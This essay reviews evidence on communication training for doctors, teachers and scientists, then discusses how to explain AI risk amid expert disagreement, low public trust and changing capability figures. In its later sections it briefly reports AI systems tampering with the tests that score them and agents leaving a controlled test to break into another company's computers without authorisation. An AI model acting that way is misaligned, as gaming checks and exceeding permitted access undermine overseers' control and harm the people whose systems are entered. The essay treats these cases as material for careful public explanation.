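Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, last updated its review of communication training in cancer care in 2018. Cochrane's *Do courses aimed at improving the way healthcare professionals communicate with people* covers 17 randomised trials with 1,240 doctors, nurses and other staff. Ten of them supplied figures that the reviewers could combine:

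| Outcome | Effect of training, in standard deviations | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking open questions | 0.25 more | Very low |
| Showing empathy | 0.18 more | Moderate |
| Giving facts only, without responding to the patient's feelings | 0.26 less | Low |
| Giving appropriate information | No difference | Moderate |
| Patients' satisfaction and their view of the communication | No difference | Very low |

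These effects are small. The speakers' average scores in Connecticut had a standard deviation of roughly 0.7, so an effect of 0.25 would be less than a fifth of a point there, far too small to detect with 29 pairs. The comparison is rough, because counts of behaviour and audience ratings are different measures, but it suggests that medicine's better reputation for training comes partly from larger trials and not only from better courses.

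Medical training therefore changes what doctors do more readily than what patients report. A rough calculation shows why that would happen even if the new behaviour helped. Suppose a course raises a behaviour by 0.25 of a standard deviation, and the correlation between that behaviour and patients' satisfaction is 0.3. If training affects satisfaction only through that behaviour, the expected gain in satisfaction is 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075 of a standard deviation. The usual rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect *d*, is

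*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²,

which here gives about 2,800 patients in each group. The true number would be higher because patients of the same doctor tend to give similar ratings. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but a weaker one would make the effect harder still to find. Failing to detect a change in satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the training was useless. It is better evidence that nobody should expect a large change.

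*Communication skills training for doctors increases patient satisfaction* (2006) reports that the patients of 174 doctors were more satisfied three months after the doctors took a three-hour workshop on avoiding legal trouble than before it. But this was only a before-and-after comparison, and doctors who know that their patients are filling in questionnaires have a reason to behave better than usual. An older review of courses for experienced doctors found improvement on half or fewer of the behaviours observed, and the best-designed studies found the fewest improvements.

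### Length, feedback and the listener in the room

It is less clear that longer medical courses work better than shorter ones. *The Need for Communication Skills Training in Oncology* describes a 2011 meta-analysis by Jürgen Barth and Priscilla Lannen, who found that training improved skills by an average of 0.54 standard deviations compared with untrained groups, and that course length made a difference. Italian guidelines, *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, recommend at least three days. They also cite the Cochrane review, which doesn't support any particular length. Its reviewers could not determine which kinds of course work best, how long the effects last or whether refresher sessions are needed.

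Smith recommends feedback during ordinary work, but it is hard to deliver. *Training to Promote Empathic Communication in Graduate Medical Education* tested a workshop followed by bedside feedback in a randomised study of 149 American trainee doctors. The intervention increased observable skills by 33%. Of the 71 trainees who completed the workshop, only 30 completed the bedside feedback, so most of that gain probably came from the workshop. Busy AI researchers would probably skip feedback too unless someone scheduled it for them.

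The British results transfer best to situations that resemble a consultation, such as briefing a legislator or answering a journalist's questions, where an explainer can see a frown and ask what was unclear. Consultations also give doctors practice, because a doctor who tries a new way of asking a question finds out within seconds whether it worked and can try again with the next patient. A researcher who records a broadcast gets no feedback while speaking. Any comments afterwards come mostly from people with strong opinions, and the next invitation may be months away. The lasting effect among cancer doctors is therefore weak evidence that a broadcaster would keep a new habit.

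Much of what medical courses teach is also only loosely related to explaining. Their most reliable effects are on empathy, while Cochrane found no difference in giving appropriate information or in clarifying and summarising it. *Discussing randomised clinical trials of cancer therapy* describes a closer parallel, a British programme for staff who recruit cancer patients to clinical trials. These staff have to explain to frightened people with no scientific training why a computer, not their doctor, will choose their treatment. According to *Communication interventions in adult and pediatric oncology*, a review of such programmes, staff explained and checked more points after the training but used fewer analogies. That is not necessarily a loss, because comparing randomisation to tossing a coin is clear but may suggest that nobody cares which treatment the patient gets.

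### Teaching teachers to explain

Teachers explain things for a living, but studies of their training haven't settled which parts of explaining people can learn. Most of the studies are very small and lack an untrained comparison group. The main early exception is a 1972 study in which Robert Miltz trained 30 future teachers and found that their explanations improved more than those of an untrained group of 30.

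A more recent German experiment comes closer to what an AI researcher has to do. Seventy-eight trainee economics teachers each had a week to prepare a ten-minute explanation of supply and demand. They gave it to an actor playing a school student, who could respond and ask questions. Forty-eight then took a course with five 90-minute sessions on what makes a good explanation and four three-hour sessions on analysing videos, including one of their own explanation. The other 30 did not take the course. Five weeks after the first explanation, everyone explained the same topic again.

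The researchers scored the films on five aspects, and only one of them improved because of the course:

| Aspect of the explanation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Order of steps, including finding out what the student knows and checking understanding | Trained group improved more |
| Interaction with the student | Both groups improved |
| Content | No change |
| Examples, analogies and pictures | No change |
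| Language | No change |

The one success is encouraging because asking what the listener knows is the best available remedy for the curse of knowledge. But the score also covered stating the aim and repeating key points, so the gain may have come from those. The trainees' examples and language did not improve, even though they had weeks to work on the same topic. This makes it less likely that rehearsal fully explains the Engage students' progress. Interaction improved in both groups, so one conversation with an actor may have taught the untrained teachers as much about interaction as the course taught the trainees.

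Teacher trainers in an earlier study thought clarity, simplicity, suitable words and good examples were among the easiest things to learn, and flexibility and enthusiasm among the hardest. The German results contradict their view of words and examples, at least for a short course.

Unlike the Connecticut study, *Promoting Adaptive Explaining Skills of Preservice Chemistry Teachers* (2025) varied the amount of practice. Trainee teachers planned explanations, were filmed giving them and then reflected on the films. Some explained three times, some twice, and some only observed. Again, only some parts of the skill improved significantly, including adapting to the listener.

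Getting people to interact more does not guarantee that they learn more about their listeners. Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, in *Benefits for Processes Cause Decrements in Outcomes*, found that training made tutors more interactive but worse at assessing what their students understood. Perhaps keeping the conversation going left them less attention for what the student was saying. The result is a problem for courses that use interaction as a sign of success. Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl, in *How to Make Instructional Explanations in Human Tutoring More Effective*, add that tutors' explanations rarely help students learn, even though tutors spend much of their time giving them. A lecturer with three hundred listeners has little reason to expect better results, since a tutor sits next to one student and can ask anything.

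Practice may also help some people more than others. Christoph Kulgemeyer and colleagues reported in 2020 that after a five-month school placement, only trainee teachers who had started with a high level of professional knowledge, which included knowledge of the subject and how to teach it, explained significantly better. AI researchers know their subject well but may know very little about teaching it, so it is hard to say which group of trainees they resemble.

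### Practice and talent

If a few weeks of practice improve only parts of explaining, perhaps years would improve the rest. The Connecticut teachers mentioned the claim that experts need about 10,000 hours of practice, a popular version of research by the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson. He and his colleagues argued that differences in performance largely reflect the amount of deliberate practice, meaning structured activities designed to improve performance.

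Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, combined the results of earlier research to test that claim. They had 157 estimates of how closely practice and performance go together, the Association for Psychological Science's *Becoming an Expert Takes More Than Practice* reports that these came from 88 studies, and more than 11,000 people had taken part. The share of the differences in performance that practice accounted for varied widely:

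| Field | Share of differences between people |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | Less than 1% |

Overall, practice explained about 12% of the differences in performance, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014). Explaining AI risk seems closer to the fields where practice explained least than to those where it explained most. But few professions have a clear measure of skill like a chess rating, and people remember their hours of practice poorly. Both problems make practice look less important than it is. Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, acknowledges that measurement error probably accounts for some of the unexplained differences. She also cites a reanalysis of chess and music in which practice explained only about a third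 of the differences, even after allowing for unreliable measures.

Ericsson replied that the meta-analysis had included many activities that he would not call deliberate practice. He used the term for training that a teacher designs for one person, with a specific goal, immediate feedback and a chance to try again. By that definition, neither giving the same conference talk every year nor attending a workshop is deliberate practice. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, object that Ericsson's side has not kept to one definition, which makes the theory difficult to test. Ericsson is right that an hour of routine work should not count the same as an hour with a coach, but his critics are also right that the theory can't be proved wrong if only effective practice qualifies.

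Neither side's figures show how much one person could improve. They describe why people differ, which depends on how much their hours of practice differ. Suppose every hour of practice adds 0.01 of a point to a speaker's audience rating, so that 50 hours add half a point for anybody. Suppose too that speakers' starting levels have a standard deviation of 0.7 and are unrelated to how much they practise. If *s* is the standard deviation of their hours, practice accounts for this share of the differences in their ratings:

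(0.01*s*)² / [0.7² + (0.01*s*)²].

The share is 2% when everybody practises for roughly the same time, with *s* at 10 hours, and 50% when *s* is 70 hours, even though an hour of practice improves skill by the same amount in both cases. A profession in which everyone trains for about as long will therefore show almost no link between practice and skill, even if nobody could do the job without training.

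Some of what looks like the effect of practice may be talent, since people who find something easy tend to do more of it. Only an experiment that assigns people to different amounts of practice could separate the two, and nobody has run one on explaining things to the public over hundreds of hours. Cheap practice partners, possibly including language models, would make such an experiment easier.

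The 10,000-hour figure should not worry anyone. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found in 2007 that chess masters had practiced for anywhere from just over 3,000 hours to more than 23,000. An AI researcher also doesn't need to be as skilled at explaining as a chess master is at chess to brief a hospital board.

### What the editors did

The largest field test of scientists who write for the public is hard to interpret, because an editor can improve an explanation without the writer improving. *Can scientists fill the science journalism void?* (Barel-Ben David, Garty and Baram-Tsabari, 2020) covers articles by 50 scientists, mostly graduate students, published on two popular Israeli news sites, Mako and Ynet. The scientists wrote for the Davidson Institute of Science Education, which supplied the articles to the sites for free.

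They had little formal training. Twice a year they could sign up for a one-day course on journalistic writing, which covered topics such as avoiding jargon. They learned the rest on the job, typically by writing one to four 500-word articles a month and going through them with editors. A science editor checked the facts and filled gaps, another editor worked on the content and language, and a former journalist made the final revisions. The editing could take a few hours or several days.

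The researchers paired 150 of these articles with articles by the sites' own reporters that had appeared in the same section within three days. They then compared how readers responded. These are the averages per article:

| Measure | Mako reporters | Mako scientists | Ynet reporters | Ynet scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 21,338 | 12,469 | 43,804 | 37,765 |
| Seconds on the page | 154 | 147 | 1,046 | 1,052 |
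| Likes | 230 | 124 | 75 | 79 |
| Comments | 9.3 | 6.6 | 60.8 | 59.4 |

Only the differences in clicks and comments on Mako were statistically significant, and both favoured the reporters. Barel-Ben David and colleagues are optimistic about this, because the scientists were competing with professionals who often had easier subjects. Their optimism is reasonable, given that about half the pairs matched a science article with a non-science one, and one of the reporters' articles was about where *Big Brother* contestants like to go on holiday.

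The results are weaker evidence of equal success than they appear. On Ynet, the scientists' articles averaged about 6,000 fewer clicks. A rough calculation from the published averages, ignoring the pairing, suggests the true difference could be anywhere from about 21,000 fewer to 9,000 more. The time on the page is also strange, since 17 minutes is far longer than most people need to read 500 words. Barel-Ben David and colleagues say the sites' undisclosed settings may explain why the times on Ynet were so much longer than on Mako. One of the three researchers had also started the programme and ran the institute's science communication unit, although the other two were independent of it.

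Clicks are a poor measure of the scientists' writing because readers choose articles by their headlines, which the news sites were free to change. Time on the page depends more on the article itself, but readers may stay because they are absorbed, confused or interrupted. The researchers did not assess the quality of the writing or test what readers had understood.

Even a perfect measure of understanding would not have shown what the training did, because the comparison included no articles by untrained scientists and no unedited ones. The institute's editors had worked on every scientist's article. Barel-Ben David and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess the effect of this editing, and point out that reporters have editors too. The results therefore show that scientists can produce articles that a mass audience will open and stay with when editors help choose the subject, correct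 the text and approve it, but not that those scientists could write such articles alone.

The editing may also have taught the scientists something. A writer who sees the same kind of sentence crossed out in ten articles will probably leave it out of the eleventh, and gets that correction on real work every few weeks. This is closer to Ericsson's idea of practice than most communication courses are. Unlike a broadcast, it also gives writers a reader's response before the public sees the result. However, all but one of the Davidson editors had science degrees, so they may have missed some of the same gaps as the writers.

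The institute could keep the scientists' drafts to find out how much of the improvement comes from the writers rather than their editors. One group of readers could answer questions about the unedited drafts of a scientist's first and twentieth articles, while another group answered the same questions about the published versions. Comparing their answers would show how much the editors had added, and whether the twentieth article needed editing as much as the first.

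## What is different about explaining AI risk?

Science communication courses mostly prepare researchers to explain findings that their colleagues accept. A geologist explaining earthquakes can describe past ones and quote figures that will still be right next year. Explaining AI risk involves problems that removing jargon or adding a good analogy does little to solve. AI specialists disagree about how dangerous the technology is, its worst possible outcomes have never happened, and its capabilities change within months. Many of the people who know most about it work for the companies that build it.

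### Experts disagree

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so at least half the researchers said 5% or less, and a minority must have given much higher figures. An explainer who quotes only the median or only the mean hides part of that spread. Both numbers summarise opinions, whereas researchers can count how many smokers get lung cancer. A fair version for the public might be: "Half the researchers who answered put the chance at 5% or less, some put it far higher, and nobody can yet check who is right."

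To explain AI risk, experts have to describe views they think are wrong in terms that the colleagues who hold them would accept. Few courses teach this skill. Colleagues may be sceptical for reasons other than not having read the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more worried after reading articles making the case for concern, but the change was too small to show that the reading had caused it.

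Researchers may fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them the audience's trust. In five experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues gave 5,780 people figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement that the figures were uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range. This suggests that researchers should give a numerical range when they have one.

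But those figures were ordinary statistics with a known margin of error, and no comparable figures exist for AI risk. A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reporting error ranges and probabilities rarely did harm, while reporting disagreement among experts often had negative effects. Explainers who are honest about the disagreement over AI risk may therefore lose some trust. They would probably lose more in the end by hiding it, because listeners can find an eminent sceptic in a few minutes and would then have reason to doubt everything else they heard.

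Risk communication, the study of how to inform people about hazards, can also help explainers identify what a disagreement is about. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the sociologist Ortwin Renn's distinction between disputes about technical facts, about whether institutions deserve trust, and about values. More information mostly helps with disputes about technical facts. Two people can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% and still disagree about whether to delay a useful medical system. More detail about machine learning would help them understand the technology but wouldn't bring them closer to agreement.

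### The worst outcomes have no precedent

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests three reasons why people find human extinction hard to think about: they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Psychologists have found each tendency in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these affect how people think about AI.

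Films and novels supply the examples of AI risk that history lacks. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because the best-known books on it tell wonderful stories, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* warns of a related error, overestimating the likelihood of whatever comes easily to mind.

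Explaining AI risk requires leading listeners from what people have observed to what they have only argued, and saying where the evidence stops. Engineers have watched AI systems tamper with the tests that score them. Companies have reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, entered computers they had no permission to use. But nobody has seen an AI system that people were permanently unable to shut down. An explainer who thinks this could happen has to give a reason for each step between those incidents and that outcome, and a listener may accept the first few steps and reject the last.

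Separating the steps also helps keep listeners from overestimating how likely a vivid story is. Suppose a scenario needs four things to happen, and a listener thinks each is 70% likely once the previous ones have occurred. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Adding a vivid fifth step would make the scenario easier to picture but less probable. Other scenarios may lead to the same outcome, though, so the outcome itself may be more likely than 24%.

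### The facts keep changing

A good talk on AI written in 2024 now describes systems that hardly anyone uses. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* says that a mistaken message is almost impossible to withdraw, and that speakers seem more credible when they are consistent. This makes updating figures awkward, because a speaker who gave a figure of one hour last year and sixteen hours this year can look unreliable even though both were true. Giving the date with every figure mostly avoids the problem. It also helps to build the talk around something that lasts, such as how reward hacking works, and use the latest figures only as illustrations.

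One figure that dates quickly is the "time horizon" published by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of computer tasks, mostly programming, and then has an AI model try the same tasks. The longer a task takes people, the less often the model tends to succeed. METR fits a curve to these results, which in simplified form is

*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*],

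where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. With *h* at 16 hours, and *b* at 1 to keep the arithmetic easy, the curve gives:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
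| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. In June, it published figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but said they were not robust. The May figure is therefore the latest one an explainer can safely use, and only as a minimum.

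Someone in a hurry might turn it into this:

> AI can now do 16 hours of work on its own.

Saying that a model can do 16 hours of work sounds like a claim about reliability, but the model fails about half the time on tasks of that length. Listeners will probably also think the model runs for 16 hours, when the figure is how long the task would take a person. "Work" suggests a job with unclear instructions and colleagues to consult, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and have results it can score.

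A better version for the hospital board would be:

> A research group called METR tests AI systems on computer tasks, mostly programming, and times skilled people doing the same tasks. In March 2026 it tested an early version of a system called Claude Mythos Preview. The system succeeded roughly half the time on tasks that take a person about 16 hours. It may do better than that, but METR's tasks are not long enough to tell. The tasks have clear instructions and results that can be checked, unlike much of the work in a hospital.

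This version leaves out the curve and the doubling time. A board choosing software this year doesn't need the doubling time, but a legislator drafting a law that takes effect in two years needs it more than anything else in the passage. This version also leaves out METR's 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon and more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the system.

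Whether succeeding "half the time" is good enough also depends on the user. That rate would be far too low for hospital payroll, but it might be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. If two attempts were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one succeeded, but a model that fails a task once may well fail it again for the same reason.

### Many experts work for the companies

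*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* gives the example of a lung cancer message paid for by a tobacco company, which people would doubt even if it were sound. A researcher at an AI company faces the same doubt. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% trusted them a lot.

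Two other surveys agree that the leaders are unpopular, but not about which ones people trust least. CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, as reported in unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026). The other survey, of 1,566 registered voters, comes from a consultancy's press release, Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026):

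| Executive | Young adults who distrust him | Voters' positive views minus negative views |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 65% | −3 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | about 75% | −33 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | about 70% | −51 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | about 70% | −66 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the young adults said whether they trusted each man to handle AI responsibly, while the voters gave a general opinion of him. Amodei warns about AI more than most executives do. He did better than Altman among voters but slightly worse among young adults, so the surveys don't show that warning the public earns its trust.

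People trust scientists outside the companies more. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% of Americans trust independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trust AI chief executives "a lot", and 34% don't trust them at all. However, the question was about making decisions, and people might want a scientist to explain a risk but not to decide what to do about it.

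In a poll, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked the more relevant question of whom people trust for guidance on AI safety. The trusted sources included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, but one respondent in five trusted nobody.

Working at a university doesn't earn an AI researcher everyone's trust. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that opinion on AI was not polarised, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. An AI researcher may therefore face political distrust even though AI itself has not become a partisan subject.

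These polls measure trust in executives and broad groups. They don't show how an audience would receive a staff researcher from an AI company, who is much more likely than a chief executive to take a communication course. That researcher can at least name their employer at the start, describe the best outside criticism of the company and say which questions they are not free to answer. A warning from inside a company might seem more believable because it appears to go against the speaker's interests. But some critics think talk of extinction serves technology companies' interests, so listeners may take the warning as advertising.

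### Jobs or extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people who want the public to act on AI risk should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They rely partly on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. But they also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, so these figures alone don't show that present harms concern people more. Their argument depends more on evidence about people's priorities. People ranked AI well below problems such as war and unemployment, and hardly anyone searched online for "AI regulation" until news reports in August 2025 linked chatbots to suicides.

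An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 short messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall.

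This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't rate them all highly. But it doesn't show how much any message would achieve. The jobs message would rank above the extinction message whether the two got 30% and 28% of readers to sign a petition or 3% and 1%. Nobody in the test signed anything, and it had no control group that read no messages. Focus groups also showed that people rarely connect worries about their own jobs with political action, which is a problem for a strategy meant to produce political action.

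Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One message, in which AI had been "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, participants would have picked mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Different wording might have changed the score for extinction too. The article's summary overstates the result by saying extinction did worst "across all demographics". Extinction came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, and second from last in some other groups.

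The aim of the test was to mobilise people. An explainer has a different aim, and the message people rank last may be the one they most need explained.

Other experiments suggest that talk of extinction does change people's views of AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

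Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already happening. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not show this drop. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about extinction, which fits the ranking that Trippenbach and colleagues found.

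*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this as support for a general rule that one fear about AI tends to add to others. The experiments justify a narrower conclusion, because they measured ordinary people's worries straight after reading a few headlines. Many who complain of distraction are thinking of newspaper space, research money and legislators' time. For example, a minister who worries about both kinds of harm may still have time for only one bill.

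Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles on catastrophic risk. Afterwards the readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but the results were inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about humans losing control. The study compared answers from before and after the reading, and the questions on testing and control were worded differently the second time, which may explain some of the change in confidence. Still, the result shows how a text can make someone more pessimistic about AI in general without clearly changing what they believe about a particular danger.

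The other 718 participants read neutral articles, and half of them read a version that described AI in human terms, such as how models "think". The wording made almost no difference to their opinions. Explainers probably don't need to worry that a single "thinks" will frighten people, but the experiment did not test whether such wording misleads readers about how the system works.

Kestin and Soares studied a much blunter message. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes in March 2026. He then spent 35 minutes answering objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about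 the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the study. The study does show that a direct statement about extinction need not make newcomers stop listening, at least when they have come to hear one, but not that they understood the argument. After about an hour, the newcomers' confidence in their own estimates had risen by 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. That looks a lot like the easiness effect, in which lay readers of a clear text trust their own judgement too much. Kestin and Soares could have tested understanding by asking the audience what most AI researchers believe, since anyone who left thinking that the typical expert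 shared their own estimate of 70% would have learned something false.

### The case for saying it plainly

Some people would rather leave extinction out of public discussion for now. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The paper argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. People insure their houses against fire for the same reason, although most houses never burn down.

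The principle doesn't determine which catastrophes deserve attention, since anyone can invent one. An explainer still has to show why the risk from AI is more than a bare possibility, and critics who call it purely hypothetical dispute that it is. Their objection is a reason to describe how weak the evidence is, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about a danger that a substantial number of specialists take seriously.

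The public already knows the idea that future AI could threaten human survival. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about it. If researchers stay silent, those people will learn about it from films and from whoever is most willing to frighten them.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about present harms will lead to independent audits, testing before release and liability rules, which could later help prevent catastrophes. That could work, though they admit that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. But a researcher who mainly fears extinction and talks only about harm to children would be hiding the reason for speaking. Listeners who found out later could fairly feel used, and trust in AI experts is already low.

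Plain speaking also helps people judge proposed remedies. An age limit protects children from harmful conversations with chatbots but does nothing about a system that its developers can't control. Voters who have heard only about the harm to children can't tell whether a law deals with the loss of control.

*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* lists reasons for caution, including that the public reacts badly to fear and has other priorities. These are good reasons not to open with ten minutes on human extinction, but an explainer can still say, "Some AI researchers think that future systems could escape human control and kill everyone, while many others think this very unlikely." Trippenbach and colleagues are probably right that listeners find concrete examples easier to care about. The explainer can therefore use a present-day case, like the repair software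 that rewrote its own test, to show what the worried researchers have in mind, without presenting it as the whole subject. The explainer can then finish with the other researchers' reply.

### Real events to describe

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had acted without authorisation. In the most widely reported case, in July, agents left a controlled test and broke into another company's computers, and neither company noticed at first. People who had relied on laboratory demonstrations and thought experiments to explain AI risk could now cite incidents with dates, victims and official reports.

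Polls since then show a worried public but no sudden change in opinion. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, nearly the same share as in March. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society in September, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, chance could easily produce a difference of nearly four points, which is more than the reported rise.

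Opinion was already worsening before July. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, reported that more people saw harm in AI than before. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled this year after improving for two years, especially among young adults. The incidents also can't fully explain what people thought by September, because 69% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed news that AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown.

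People do want more caution. The same poll found that 55% favoured slowing AI development, and an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought it was moving too quickly (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But people can want a slowdown without knowing how an agent could exceed its instructions, and none of these polls tested whether they knew.

The most useful finding for an explainer is that people worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents doing harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI harming people on its own, but even more worried about people misusing it. Many listeners who hear that AI agents broke into a company will therefore assume that a criminal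 sent them. The explainer has to say early on that nobody sent them, or the audience will think the story is about misuse.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and imply motives without evidence. "The AI escaped", for example, suggests a prisoner who wanted to be free. It is safer to start with what the agents were supposed to do, what limits their developers had set and what the agents did instead, and to leave out motives unless investigators have evidence of them. Described this way, a real incident supports the limited but important claim that agents can cross a boundary without anyone telling them to. It isn't evidence that they want power, or that a more capable system would be impossible to stop.

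One incident also does not show how often such incidents happen. To judge that, listeners would need to know how many similar tests ended without trouble, and if the company has not published that number, the explainer should say so.

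## Can language models supply the missing skill?

A researcher who has to brief a hospital board on Thursday has no time for a 15-week course and will probably open a chatbot. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn technical text into plain English in seconds. She could ask one to write the explanation, edit her draft, or interview her for practice. Of the three, only practice is meant to make her better at explaining. She keeps most of the control over what to leave out if the model edits her draft, but not if it writes the explanation.

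### Writing the explanation

In an early comparison, a language model wrote somewhat plainer summaries than scientists did. The journal *PNAS* asks authors for a technical abstract and a short "significance statement" for readers outside their field. *From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) found that scientists hardly changed their language between the two. On the Flesch scale, where the Connecticut trainees' talks scored about 60, the abstracts averaged 12.5 and the statements 13.0. Markowitz then gave 800 of the abstracts to OpenAI's GPT-4, along with the journal's instructions. Its statements were still very hard to read, averaging 17.6, but they used noticeably more everyday words.

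He showed pairs of statements to American readers without telling them who had written which. The first 274 readers rated the writer of GPT-4's statements as more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent. When another 250 people read a wider selection, the gains in credibility and trust were too small to distinguish from chance. These readers summarised the research better in their own words after reading GPT-4's version, but did not do significantly better on a multiple-choice comprehension question.

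The comparison favoured GPT-4. Markowitz chose the pairs in which GPT-4's wording was plainer than the scientists' by the widest margin. The journal had also told the scientists to write for other scientists, not for the public. Two OpenAI models marked the readers' summaries. They were not told which version each reader had seen, but they may have given higher marks to phrases that resembled GPT-4's.

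*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, 2025) found the opposite for understanding. Its 150 readers rated summaries by models about as highly as summaries by people, but understood the human ones significantly better. The people who wrote them, unlike the scientists in *PNAS*, were writing for lay readers, which may explain the conflict. Models have a harder time outperforming experts who are trying to reach the public than experts who aren't.

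Many comparisons use only ratings or readability measures, so they would miss a difference like the one Guo found. For example, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, compared 18 summaries by people with 18 by ChatGPT-4o and found the model's at least as readable and informative. But *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that models' very short summaries could be harder to read than the abstracts they summarized.

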